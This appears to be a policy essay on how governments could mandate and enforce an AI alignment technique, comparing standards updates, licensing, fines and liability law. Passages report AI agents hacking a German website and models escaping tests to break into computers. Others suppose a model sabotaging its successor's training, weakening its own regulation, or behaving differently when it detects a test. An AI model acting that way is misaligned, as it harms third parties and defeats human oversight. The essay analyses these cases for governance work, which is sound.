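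The government also forces everyone to move to new standards from time to time. FIPS 140-3 took effect in September 2019, and certificates under its predecessor lost their active status on 21 September 2026, when some companies' new modules were still waiting to be certified. FedRAMP left those companies to choose whether to switch to another validated module, keep the old one and record the risk, or use the new one before it was certified. Companies have more notice of the next transition. In October 2026 NIST finished a plan to deprecate today's two main families of public-key encryption after 2030 (Ivezic 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*).

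Slow selection also gives researchers time to find flaws. NIST spent nearly eight years, from 2016 to 2024, choosing its first post-quantum standards, while researchers around the world tried to break the candidates. One candidate, SIKE, survived until 2022, when two researchers broke it in about an hour on an ordinary processor. If a legislature had mandated SIKE in 2020, agencies would have had to adopt insecure encryption.

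### A favorite loses ground

Alignment research has its own example of a candidate technique that looked less promising after a year or two. In a 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei called working out what models are thinking "a task of overriding importance". At the time, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to fully understand a model's mechanisms by breaking the model into understandable parts and describing how they interact.

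In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining models' mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were progressing better. Anthropic was already building monitors on them, though the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

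Neither team gave up on interpretability, and not everyone shares their view of the more ambitious goal. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the best-known evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled. If Cammarata is right, researchers could return to the older approach.

If Congress had responded to Amodei's essay by requiring a complete mechanistic account of every frontier model, then by the end of 2026 developers would have been legally required to produce something that two of the leading teams no longer treated as their main goal. A law that required developers to "examine the model's internal activity for signs of deception" would have stayed relevant longer, but it would have given inspectors much less to check.

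Developers often watch for misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning, but this rival technique has also been getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A law requiring such monitoring could therefore become less useful even if every developer complied.

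### Five ways to update a rule

A regulator needs different tools for adopting a better technique and for responding when the old one stops working. It can take some months to adopt a better technique if the old one still works reasonably well, but it has to act within days if the old one stops working.

| Tool | Who decides | How long it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to a fixed edition of a standard | Legislature or agency | A new rule for each edition, often years | The text goes stale |
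| Refer to the current edition | Standards body | As often as it revises, commonly every two or three years | Private people make law |
| Allow an equivalent method | Regulator, on the developer's evidence | Months or years, unless the law sets a deadline | The regulator may sit on requests |
| Set an expiry date | Legislature or agency, in advance | Fixed, such as five years | Protection may lapse |
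| Issue an emergency order | Head of the agency | Days | It can stop a practice but rarely supplies a better one |

US federal agencies may refer only to a fixed edition of a standard, so officials have to approve each revision before it binds anyone. This keeps officials in control, but the law falls behind. For example, the US rule FIPS 140-3 refers to an international standard from 2012, which was already seven years old when the rule took effect.

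Referring to the current edition is much faster. ASME now revises its boiler code every two years, and a state that adopted each edition automatically would not need a new vote for each one. But the Constitution limits how much power a legislature can give to private groups. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a system in which producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission approved, changed or rejected them.

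The coal cases matter for AI because few people know how to align a frontier model, and most of them work for the companies the law would regulate. If they could change the required technique on their own, the biggest developers would be writing rules for their smaller rivals. An alignment law could instead follow the arrangement the court upheld. Engineers would propose a revision to M, and the regulator would have perhaps 60 days to accept or reject it.

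If the law allows equivalent methods, how soon developers can use one depends on how quickly the regulator reviews the application. Volkswagen and BMW both asked NHTSA for temporary exemptions for adaptive headlights, arguing that the lights were at least as safe as the standard required. NHTSA denied both requests on the day it published the new rule allowing such headlights, when the companies no longer needed exemptions. A deadline for decisions would help. If the regulator missed it, the safer default for alignment would be to keep requiring M, since researchers have already shown that M works and only the applicant vouches for the alternative.

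Expiry dates make someone look at a rule again. The validation certificate for the Go programming language's cryptographic module, issued in November 2026, expires in November 2031. But a legislature that misses a deadline can remove a protection by accident. American rules on securing chemical plants against terrorists lapsed in July 2023 because Congress did not renew them, and inspectors lost their authority. An alignment law could avoid this by setting a date for reviewing M while requiring developers to keep using it until the regulator replaced it.

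Emergency orders are the fastest tool. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. An AI regulator could suspend models if researchers found that M had stopped working on them. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, long before the act's other measures. However, airlines could inspect the panels and fly the aircraft again within weeks, whereas if M failed, developers might have no other known technique to use.

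### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act depends heavily on technical standards that did not exist when it became law. Besides imposing duties on frontier developers, the act regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Its requirements for these uses are broad, and European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail. A company that follows their harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the law those standards cover.

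In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies to finish the standards by the end of April 2025. The work ran into 2026, even though most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties until as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies could therefore cite the late standards as a reason to delay the law.

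The act gives the Commission a fallback. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, it can write "common specifications" that serve the same purpose. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models was faster to produce. Drafting began in September 2024 and finished in July 2025, about ten weeks late, and the drafters did not need the agreement of national standards bodies. If a mandate for M had to wait for a harmonised standard, a developer would have a strong incentive to send experts to the committee to delay it by arguing.

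### Who would judge the new technique?

All of these tools need people who can tell whether a new technique is better than the old one. The UK AI Security Institute has been the best equipped of the government bodies, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It advertised salaries of up to about £145,000. The EU planned for more than 140 employees when it set up its AI Office in 2024, but that number included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office promotes AI as well as regulating it.

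The American body began with much less. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor. If each inspection repeats the alignment stage of one large training run, at about $1 million as in the earlier example, the full $10 million would cover ten inspections and leave nothing for salaries. Pay is also a problem, because the general federal scale stops just short of $200,000, while leading developers have advertised base salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, plus shares.

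Other regulators have got around both limits. The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it oversees, and US banking regulators can pay more than the general scale allows. Frontier developers could easily afford such fees. A regulator might still struggle to hire, because many of the best candidates would come from a developer and hope to return to one. Their experience would help them spot a weak method, but they might be reluctant to reject an application from a possible future employer.

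### Could AI speed up the rules?

NIST is already trying to speed up validation with ordinary automation. Its program still relies on manual steps, and NIST (2026) acknowledges in a draft that reviews have "struggled to keep pace" with new software. Its automation project would have laboratories submit test evidence in a standard machine-readable format. An alignment regulator could require this from the start. A developer's application for a new method would then include training records and test results that the regulator's software could check.

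AI models could do more of the work, such as comparing a proposed technique with M on hundreds of test scenarios, sorting public comments and drafting the rule. This would help most where a shortage of staff causes the delay, as in the cryptography queue. It would have done little for adaptive headlights. Toyota had waited more than eight years by the time Congress acted, and NHTSA then finished the rule in only about three months. The agency had already proposed a rule in 2018, so faster drafting would not have removed most of the delay. Some evidence also takes time to collect even with capable AI, such as whether a new training method still works after a year of real use.

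The regulator would probably also use models made by the companies it regulates. A model that M had failed to align could weaken the rule meant to correct it, perhaps by overlooking a flaw in the evidence. Officials could use models from several developers to check each draft, although those models might share the same weakness. An American official who signed the rule would also have to give adequate reasons for it in court, and a model's recommendation is unlikely to be enough.

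## Should approval come before release, or penalties after a violation?

A government can enforce an alignment mandate before or after a developer acts. Under licensing, the developer may not train, use or release a model until a regulator approves it. Under after-the-fact enforcement, the developer needs no approval but faces penalties if it breaks the law or causes harm. American law uses both approaches. Drug companies need approval before they sell a new medicine, while carmakers certify their own vehicles and face recalls and fines if the certification was wrong.

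### Shavell's four considerations

The economist Steven Shavell explained when each approach works better in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared lawsuits after an accident with safety rules that apply beforehand, and argued that the choice depends on four things:

- Who knows more about the risk. If companies know much more than officials, the officials' rules will often be wrong. It is then better to let companies decide and make them pay for any harm.
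- Whether the company could pay. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to prevent an accident that would cost more than that.
- Whether the company might escape a lawsuit. Victims may not know who harmed them, or the harm may take years to appear.
- How much the system costs to run. Courts deal only with accidents that happen, but inspectors have to check careful companies as well as careless ones.

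Knowledge and administrative costs usually favor lawsuits, while the risk that whoever causes harm can't pay for it or escapes a lawsuit favors rules. Shavell thought many serious hazards call for both.

If the law requires developers to use method M, the regulator can fine a developer for skipping it even if nobody has been hurt. This option falls between approval before release and liability after harm, and it changes how Shavell's considerations apply.

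Developers now know far more about alignment than officials do. The gap would be narrower in the hypothetical case, because M's steps are public and researchers have established that it works, but a developer would still know more than officials about its own model. The European Commission can now demand a developer's documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. But Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these choices.

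Inability to pay is a serious problem for lawsuits but a smaller one for fines, because a fine has to outweigh only what the developer gains by breaking the rule, not the damage an accident would do. Suppose an accident would cost society $1 trillion, the developer is worth $100 billion, and M costs $3 billion and cuts the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. Using M reduces society's expected loss by $10 billion but the developer's by only $1 billion, since the developer can't lose more than it owns. Skipping M therefore leaves the developer $2 billion better off. A regulator that catches 95% of violations could deter this with a fine just above $2.1 billion, which the developer can afford.

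Fines also help when victims can't trace the harm. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for each other. The public learned of it in September, weeks after company officials did, according to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). A person harmed by an unidentified agent has nobody to sue. But an inspector can replay the alignment stage of training to find out whether the developer skipped M, even if no victim has come forward.

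Running costs matter less than usual because there are few developers to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five, and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. It also warns that a requirement to test before release would only be as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act, described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, plus fees from developers and auditors. If five developers released models as fast as Google did in the autumn of 2026, CAISI would have about 150 models to check each year, and the $100 million would provide about $670,000 for each. That is less than the $1 million cost of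 replaying an alignment stage in the earlier example, so CAISI would need the fees or would have to cover minor variants with a single approval.

On these four considerations, fines for skipping M are much better than lawsuits alone, and licensing would be affordable. The choice between fines and licensing depends on how much harm a model could do before an inspector discovered the violation.

### How early the check would have to come

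A model can do damage before its developer releases it. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complained that AI developers still set their own rules even though some of their models have escaped from tests and broken into other firms' computers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Developers also use new models to help build the next ones, so a misaligned model could sabotage its successor's training months before customers saw either model.

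Suppose a model trained without the required alignment technique has a 1% chance each month of causing an irreversible accident, and its developer uses it internally for three months before release. A license required only at release would do nothing about the roughly 3% chance of an accident before then. Because the technique is applied during training, a regulator could check for it well before release.

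Before training begins, a regulator has no model to test, but could confirm that the developer plans to use M and has set up the necessary records, which nobody could reconstruct later. Advance notice would be enough, because a full review would leave expensive computers idle without showing whether the model would turn out to be aligned. American bills already cover the start of training. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applied to any company that had "trained, or initiated training of" a model above 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

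Once the developer has applied M, inspectors can replay that part of the training and test the result before employees start using the model. The hard part is defining internal use, because developers have to run a model to find out whether it is aligned, and reinforcement learning often involves running it as an agent in a simulated environment. A law could allow this testing and training in a sealed environment, and require approval before the model gets access to the company's code, its network or the internet.

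Frequent updates also make approval before release difficult. If a developer made a new internal version every week and each review took 30 days, about four versions would always be waiting for approval. The regulator could instead approve the first version and let the developer update it, provided the developer recorded the later training and repeated M where necessary.

By the time of release, the regulator can draw on evidence from months of internal use, and everyone can tell when a release has happened. If the developer plans to publish the weights, review before release is the last chance to stop the model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The review could be short for a model that has already passed an internal check. The inspector would confirm that the weights are the approved ones, or that the records account for every change since approval.

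### What drug approval prevents and delays

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture without testing its safety, killing more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug.

The law's value became clear with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. An American company applied to sell it in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence. The application was still pending when doctors abroad discovered the danger. The United States had fewer than 20 known cases, and those occurred partly because the company had already given trial tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, which the law allowed.

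An alignment license that applied only at release would have the same gap. Congress closed it for drugs in 1962 by regulating the trials too. Today a company must file its plans before first testing a new drug on people, and can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

The 1962 law also required proof that a drug works, and critics blame it for keeping useful drugs off the market. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year to about 16 after the law. Some of that decline probably had other causes, since *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) found that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, though by less than in the United States.

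Better evidence on delay comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. But deadlines may also let more unsafe drugs through. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA officials disputed its data.

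Approval can also miss a danger. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A team led by an FDA scientist estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

An alignment license should take less time than drug approval, which takes years mostly because human trials do. Replaying a short stretch of training might take days, but it would show only that the developer had used M. A quick test of the model, like the Vioxx trials, could miss a fault that appears only after long use, so the regulator would still have to monitor the model after approving it.

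AI regulators would share drug regulators' bias toward delay, because officials who approve something dangerous can expect to see the victims on the news, while people who would have benefited from a delayed product rarely know it. Fees and deadlines encourage faster approval, and the evidence from 1992 suggests that they did more good than harm.

### The White House reviews

The United States already reviews some models before release. President Trump planned to sign an executive order on such reviews in May 2026 but postponed signing it over concerns about American competitiveness. The version he signed on 2 June cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

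The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to set up a process with three main steps:

1. The government measures a model's hacking ability with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
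3. The government and the developer choose the partners that get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defenses.

Taking part is legally voluntary, but developers have less choice in practice. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing", yet executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the details (Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. In July CNBC reported that the White House had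 begun deciding which companies could use the latest models, though an official denied that it approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

The administration completed its review framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders don't know exactly which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

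The reviews would be a poor basis for an alignment mandate because they are designed to measure what a model can do, not whether its developer trained it properly. A misaligned model with modest hacking skills might never be reviewed. The framework also exempts open-weight models from American companies. People familiar with it told Ramkumar that it was likely to cover the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not those from Meta or SpaceX. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so the exemption is hard to justify if irreversible harm is the main reason for checking models in advance. The exemption is less dangerous for now because most open models are less capable than the best closed ones.

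### Four proposals in Congress

Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills on frontier AI as of early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which began as a bipartisan bill in July. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Anthropic has circulated a fourth proposal, which Politico obtained and published in October.

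| Proposal | Who tests | What standard applies | Who can block a model | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent auditors | The model needs federal approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent auditors | No binding federal safety standard | The government, through the Commerce Department | Blocking power does not depend on prior approval |
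| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | The commerce secretary | Before internal use and before release; most measures start after 18 months, emergency orders almost at once |
| Anthropic's draft | Auditors who certify themselves | No federal standard; blocking requires an imminent catastrophic risk | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Periodic evaluations |

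None of the four names an alignment technique. The SAFE draft comes closest to what a mandate for M would need, because it would have government evaluators test models before employees used them and let the government set safety standards. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Like MONITOR and FRONTIER, it would leave stronger state laws in place.

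The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure and auditing. The text introduced in July provides for federal oversight of "development and deployment" (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*), and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* describes a power to suspend either. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's November revision added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. But without binding standards, a regulator could not order every developer to use M.

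Anthropic's draft would make blocking a model much harder. To be blocked, a model would have to create a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Auditors who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)).

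The department would then have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to either the department or the auditors. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of leaving it in use (cited in Hashim 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and never let the department set safety standards. Under these terms, the government could stop a model whose developer skipped M only if it could prove that disaster was imminent. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

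### The case against licensing

The White House reviews illustrate a common worry that licensing favors established companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out. Even published rules can have this effect. Lawyers, record-keeping and a secure site for inspectors might cost a developer $5 million a year, which is trivial for a company that spends billions but could put one that spends $20 million out of business. Established companies could also lobby for stricter requirements to keep rivals out.

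A mandate for M could limit this advantage. The steps of M would be public, the law could apply only to models at the frontier, and the regulator could set its fees in proportion to a developer's spending. Small companies would still bear these costs as they approached the frontier, but their models would then also start to pose the risks that justify the license.

Licensing also gives officials power over companies they may dislike. An administration could delay a critic's model or approve a friend's without a proper check. Hashim sees Anthropic's draft as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". He quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic worries more that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than that the government will be unable to enforce them against everyone.

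This danger is real, but it is a better argument against vague licenses than against licensing in general. An official who must decide whether a model is "safe" can nearly always find a reason to refuse. Whether the developer ran M as the law describes is a much narrower question, and a court can check the official's answer against the training records. The law could require officials to give written reasons for a refusal and courts to rule within weeks. The executive branch already influences releases under an unpublished framework, so such a statute might reduce its discretion.

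Delay is harder to avoid. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 two months apart, so a 30-day wait would take up half the time between those releases. Delay can also reduce safety, because a model that finds flaws in software can help defenders fix them before attackers use them. The executive order allows for this by giving selected partners early access.

Inspectors already stationed at the company could do much of the review during training. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. A deadline for the regulator, like the FDA's 30 days for human trials, would keep the remaining wait predictable. However, letting developers proceed whenever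 the regulator missed the deadline would reward companies for overwhelming it with paperwork, so the review period should start only when the training records are complete.

### Harm that no fine can undo

A fine can deter a developer that would deliberately skip M to save time. It does much less to prevent mistakes by a developer that intends to use M, because that developer doesn't know it is breaking the law. For example, someone might load the wrong dataset or lose part of the alignment stage when a training run restarts. An inspection before internal use could catch the mistake, while a penalty would come after the model had been running for months.

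Penalties also deter less as the potential gain from a violation grows. A company may accept even a multibillion-dollar fine if it expects its next model to dominate the industry, or if it will go bankrupt without that model. And if a model escaped human control or helped someone start a pandemic, punishing its developer would not repair the damage, and in the worst case nobody would be left to impose the punishment.

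Defenders of after-the-fact enforcement can answer that a regulator could switch off a dangerous model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it in an emergency (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). This is a good answer to many kinds of harm when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the company can withdraw it in minutes, whereas a carmaker may need months to recall a faulty car.

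But an emergency order works only if someone notices the problem in time and officials can still shut the model down. Officials would have had trouble stopping the German website hack as it happened, since OpenAI itself apparently learned of it much later. They could not switch off an open-weight model once thousands of people had copied it.

The case for licensing is therefore strongest when a developer gives a new model access to its internal systems or publishes a model's weights, because the developer may be unable to reverse either decision. For a model that had passed the internal check and stayed on the developer's own servers, the regulator could rely mainly on inspections, emergency orders and fines. The developer could update its product without waiting for permission, as long as it could show from its records that it had kept using M.

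## Could liability lawsuits do the work of a mandate?

Unlike licensing, inspections and fines, lawsuits don't require a new statute or a regulator to enforce it, because American courts already make people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. If a developer skipped a technique that works and someone got hurt, a court might find the developer careless. That would give other developers a reason to use the technique.

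The legal term for this kind of carelessness is negligence. Suppose a developer trains its purchasing agent without method M, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers and destroys its records. To win compensation, the supplier has to prove four things:

- Duty: the developer owed the supplier reasonable care.
- Breach: a reasonable developer would have used M.
- Causation: the break-in would not have happened if the developer had used M.
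- Damage: the supplier suffered a loss that the law compensates.

If the agent had tried to break in and failed, the supplier would have no claim, however dangerous the attempt was.

### When a whole industry lags behind

A developer accused of breach would probably answer that its competitors don't use M either. American courts have sometimes rejected this defense. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage in Delaware in fair weather, but a gale rose the next day and two barges sank off New Jersey. Radio reports had forecast stronger winds, and four other tows had taken shelter. The two tugs' crews missed the reports because the only radios on board were their personal sets, which didn't work.

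In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugs liable for lacking working radios, even though only one company on their coast supplied them. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reproduces much of Judge Learned Hand's opinion. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that an industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices." He concluded that the tugs should have had radios because a suitable set was cheap and fairly reliable. The court technically found the tugs unseaworthy, but lawyers treat the case as a leading authority on negligence.

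*Helling v. Carey* (1974) went further. Barbara Helling had seen the same eye doctors for years before they tested her for glaucoma at age 32. By then she had lost much of her sight. Experts on both sides agreed that doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington State ruled that the doctors were negligent anyway, because the test was simple, harmless and inexpensive.

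The court did not calculate what routine testing would have cost. Doctors would have had to test about 25,000 younger patients to find one case. At a hypothetical $4 a test, that comes to $100,000, plus the cost of following up false alarms. Saving someone's sight may well be worth that much, but the expense is not obviously trivial.

Most courts give custom more weight than the court did in *Helling*. In ordinary negligence cases, following the industry's usual practice is good evidence of reasonable care, though a jury may still find the defendant negligent. Most states judge doctors by what other doctors do, and few courts have followed *Helling*. Washington's legislature tried to restore the usual rule in 1975, but the state's supreme court held in 1979 that *Helling* still applied.

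AI developers would probably face the ordinary rule, since American courts have mostly refused to treat programmers as a profession that sets its own standard of care. If M met the five conditions set out earlier, it would be available, affordable and known to work, like the tugboat radio. One leading developer's use of M could then count against developers that didn't use it. But a court would decide this only after an accident, and the decision could take years. The *T.J. Hooper* ruling came four years after the storm, and the *Helling* ruling came more than five years after the diagnosis.

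### How much care is enough?

Hand later expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. A precaution is worth taking if its cost, B, is less than the chance of the accident it prevents, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose the alignment technique costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. Its expected savings are $100 million, twice its cost, so leaving it out looks negligent. The same is true for any reduction of more than half a percentage point. But juries rarely do this calculation, and judges usually tell them to ask what a reasonable person would have done.

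The developer will make the same choice only if it expects to pay for the accident. If victims have a 40% chance of winning, M saves the developer only $40 million in expected damages, less than the $50 million it costs. Victims would need at least an even chance of winning for M to be worth buying.

Even a perfect court can't make a developer pay more than it owns, which matters most for very large accidents. Suppose the harm would be $10 trillion, the developer has assets of $1 trillion, and M cuts the chance of the accident by 0.01 percentage points. Using M would save society $1 billion in expectation, but it would save the developer only $100 million, or one ten-thousandth of its assets. If M costs $300 million, the developer won't use it, even if it knows it would lose every lawsuit.

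In this example, the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer reason to spend up to a tenth of what society should be willing to spend on precautions. That share is the developer's assets divided by the harm, so it doesn't depend on how likely the accident is. Shavell counted this inability to pay for the full harm as a reason to favor safety rules, and a fine for skipping M largely avoids the problem.

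### Proving that the missing technique caused the harm

Causation was easy to show in the tugboat case. According to H2O's *The T.J. Hooper*, the cargo owners produced evidence that the tug captains would have turned back if they had heard the forecast. Plaintiffs suing an AI developer could not get the same kind of evidence about what a differently trained model would have done.

A victim could instead rely on statistics. Courts generally require proof that the lack of a precaution more likely than not caused the harm. If the chance of an accident is r without M and s with it, and there is no other evidence, the chance that M would have prevented a particular accident is (r − s)/r. This exceeds one half only if M cuts the risk by more than half. Some American courts have applied the same reasoning in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals, asking for evidence that exposure at least doubled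 the risk of a disease.

Under this test, a victim can lose even when the developer was plainly negligent. In the $50 million example, if M cuts the risk from 1.5% to 0.5%, there is a 67% chance that it would have prevented the accident, so the victim can win. If M cuts the risk from 10% to 9%, the expected saving is the same, but that chance is only 10%, so the victim loses. A developer could therefore escape paying because its model was so likely to cause an accident even with M.

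Published results for alignment techniques fall both above and below the 50% chance of preventing the harm that a plaintiff would generally have to show. Anthropic's first set of training examples cut misalignment in its tests from 22% to 15%, which would give a chance of only 32%. Li and colleagues' method cut it from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model, which would give 93%. But these figures come from artificial tests, and a developer's lawyers would argue that they don't apply to a real incident involving a different model.

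Software can provide a kind of evidence that medicine can't. An expert could restore the model from a copy saved before alignment training, apply M, and run both this version and the released one through the same incident thousands of times. The expert would need the developer's weights, data and code, which a court can order the developer to hand over. Repeating the alignment stage alone would cost about $1 million in the earlier example, too much for most victims unless many joined one lawsuit. The models might also detect that the reconstruction is a test and behave differently.

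Liability is even harder to assign when other people's actions contribute to the harm. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Manus, a Chinese startup's commercial agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a company had used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target for a lawsuit, whether or not its model was the main cause.

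Courts and legislatures can relax the rule. Some states let a patient recover part of the damages when a doctor's mistake reduced the chance of survival by less than half. A similar rule for AI would award a third of the loss if there were a one-third chance that M would have prevented it. A new EU directive on defective products lets a court presume causation if the victim shows that causation is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The directive is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

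### AI injury cases so far

The American injury cases of 2026 mostly concern what a chatbot told its user. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new lawsuits in San Francisco that accuse OpenAI of negligence, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In another suit, parents say ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter, who had epilepsy, to reduce the medicine keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A California man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT lacked safeguards and that its responses deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). The plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations.

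OpenAI disputes that it owed any duty in a case about the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Courts are often reluctant to make one party responsible for another's crime. OpenAI's argument would be weaker if an AI agent broke into a computer that nobody had told it to attack, because the harm would not result from another person's crime.

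*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the company's chatbots, led to an early ruling on duty. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. The judge found that the teenager's mother had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk. The judge also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

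Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, which matters because a company can be liable for a defective product even if the company was careful in making it. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing whether defendants could safely be released before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. The EU directive explicitly defines software as a product, but it covers only harm to individuals, not a company's losses.

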